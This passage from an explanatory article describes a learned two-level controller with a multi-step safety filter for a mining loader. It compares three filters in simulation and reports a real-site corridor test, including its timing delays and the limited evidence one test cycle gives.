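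Roullier and colleagues avoid this problem by splitting the control into two levels. At the lower level, a learned controller acts 100 times a second to follow speed commands. They trained it on a neural-network model of the loader, then ran it on the real machine without further training. In a test with a varying speed command, it lagged by about 1.3 seconds, compared with 3.8 seconds for a conventional controller. With this controller, a few equations can describe how the loader responds to commands.

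At the upper level, a second learned policy proposes speed and steering commands four times a second. The filter corrects them using the simple equations and a horizon of 15 steps, or 3.75 seconds. Every plan must end with enough room to stop. At a steady 2 metres per second, the stopping formula requires about 3.3 metres, plus an allowance for the swing of the loader's body.

Roullier and colleagues set the margin for model error using recorded drives. They ran the model's equations from measured states with the recorded commands for at least a full horizon, followed by a stop, and used the largest distance between the predicted and real positions as the margin. This suits the filter's fallback, which is to follow an old plan and then stop. The filter applies the same margin at every step of the plan, which is stricter than necessary for the first few steps because the prediction has had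 little time to drift. The margin covers only errors as large as those in the recordings, and new ground conditions could cause larger ones.

Three filters were compared on one simulated route with obstacles: a one-step filter, a multi-step filter covering the whole plan, and a third that also penalises the distance of both halves of the loader from the policy's intended path.

| Measure | One step | Whole plan | Whole plan and path |
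|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the reference | 1.65 m (first 27 s) | 3.60 m | 1.49 m |
| Average speed correction | 1.304 m/s | 0.010 m/s | 0.022 m/s |
| Average steering correction | 0.027 rad | 0.072 rad | 0.082 rad |
| Smallest distance to an obstacle | 0.17 m | 1.59 m | 1.08 m |
| Time to finish | Did not finish | 177 s | 137 s |

The one-step filter started chattering in front of the first obstacle and never passed it. The third filter made larger corrections than the second but stayed much closer to the reference and finished 40 seconds sooner. The second filter would have ranked higher if the filters had been compared by the size of their corrections.

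The team tested the third filter on the real loader during a production cycle through narrow corridors. They deliberately placed the reference path 0.75 metres from a wall, so the loader, which is about 3 metres wide, would have hit the wall if its centre had followed the path. The filter kept the loader's side about half a metre from the walls and then returned the loader to the path.

The timing was less reassuring, because commands were due every 0.25 seconds but arrived every 0.28 on average, and one took 0.59. That longest delay came while the loader was moving slowly towards its final stop. At 2 metres per second, it would have travelled about 0.7 metres in the extra 0.34 seconds, more than its distance from the wall. The test also covered only one cycle, so it shows that the system can work on a real site but gives almost no evidence of how often it would fail.
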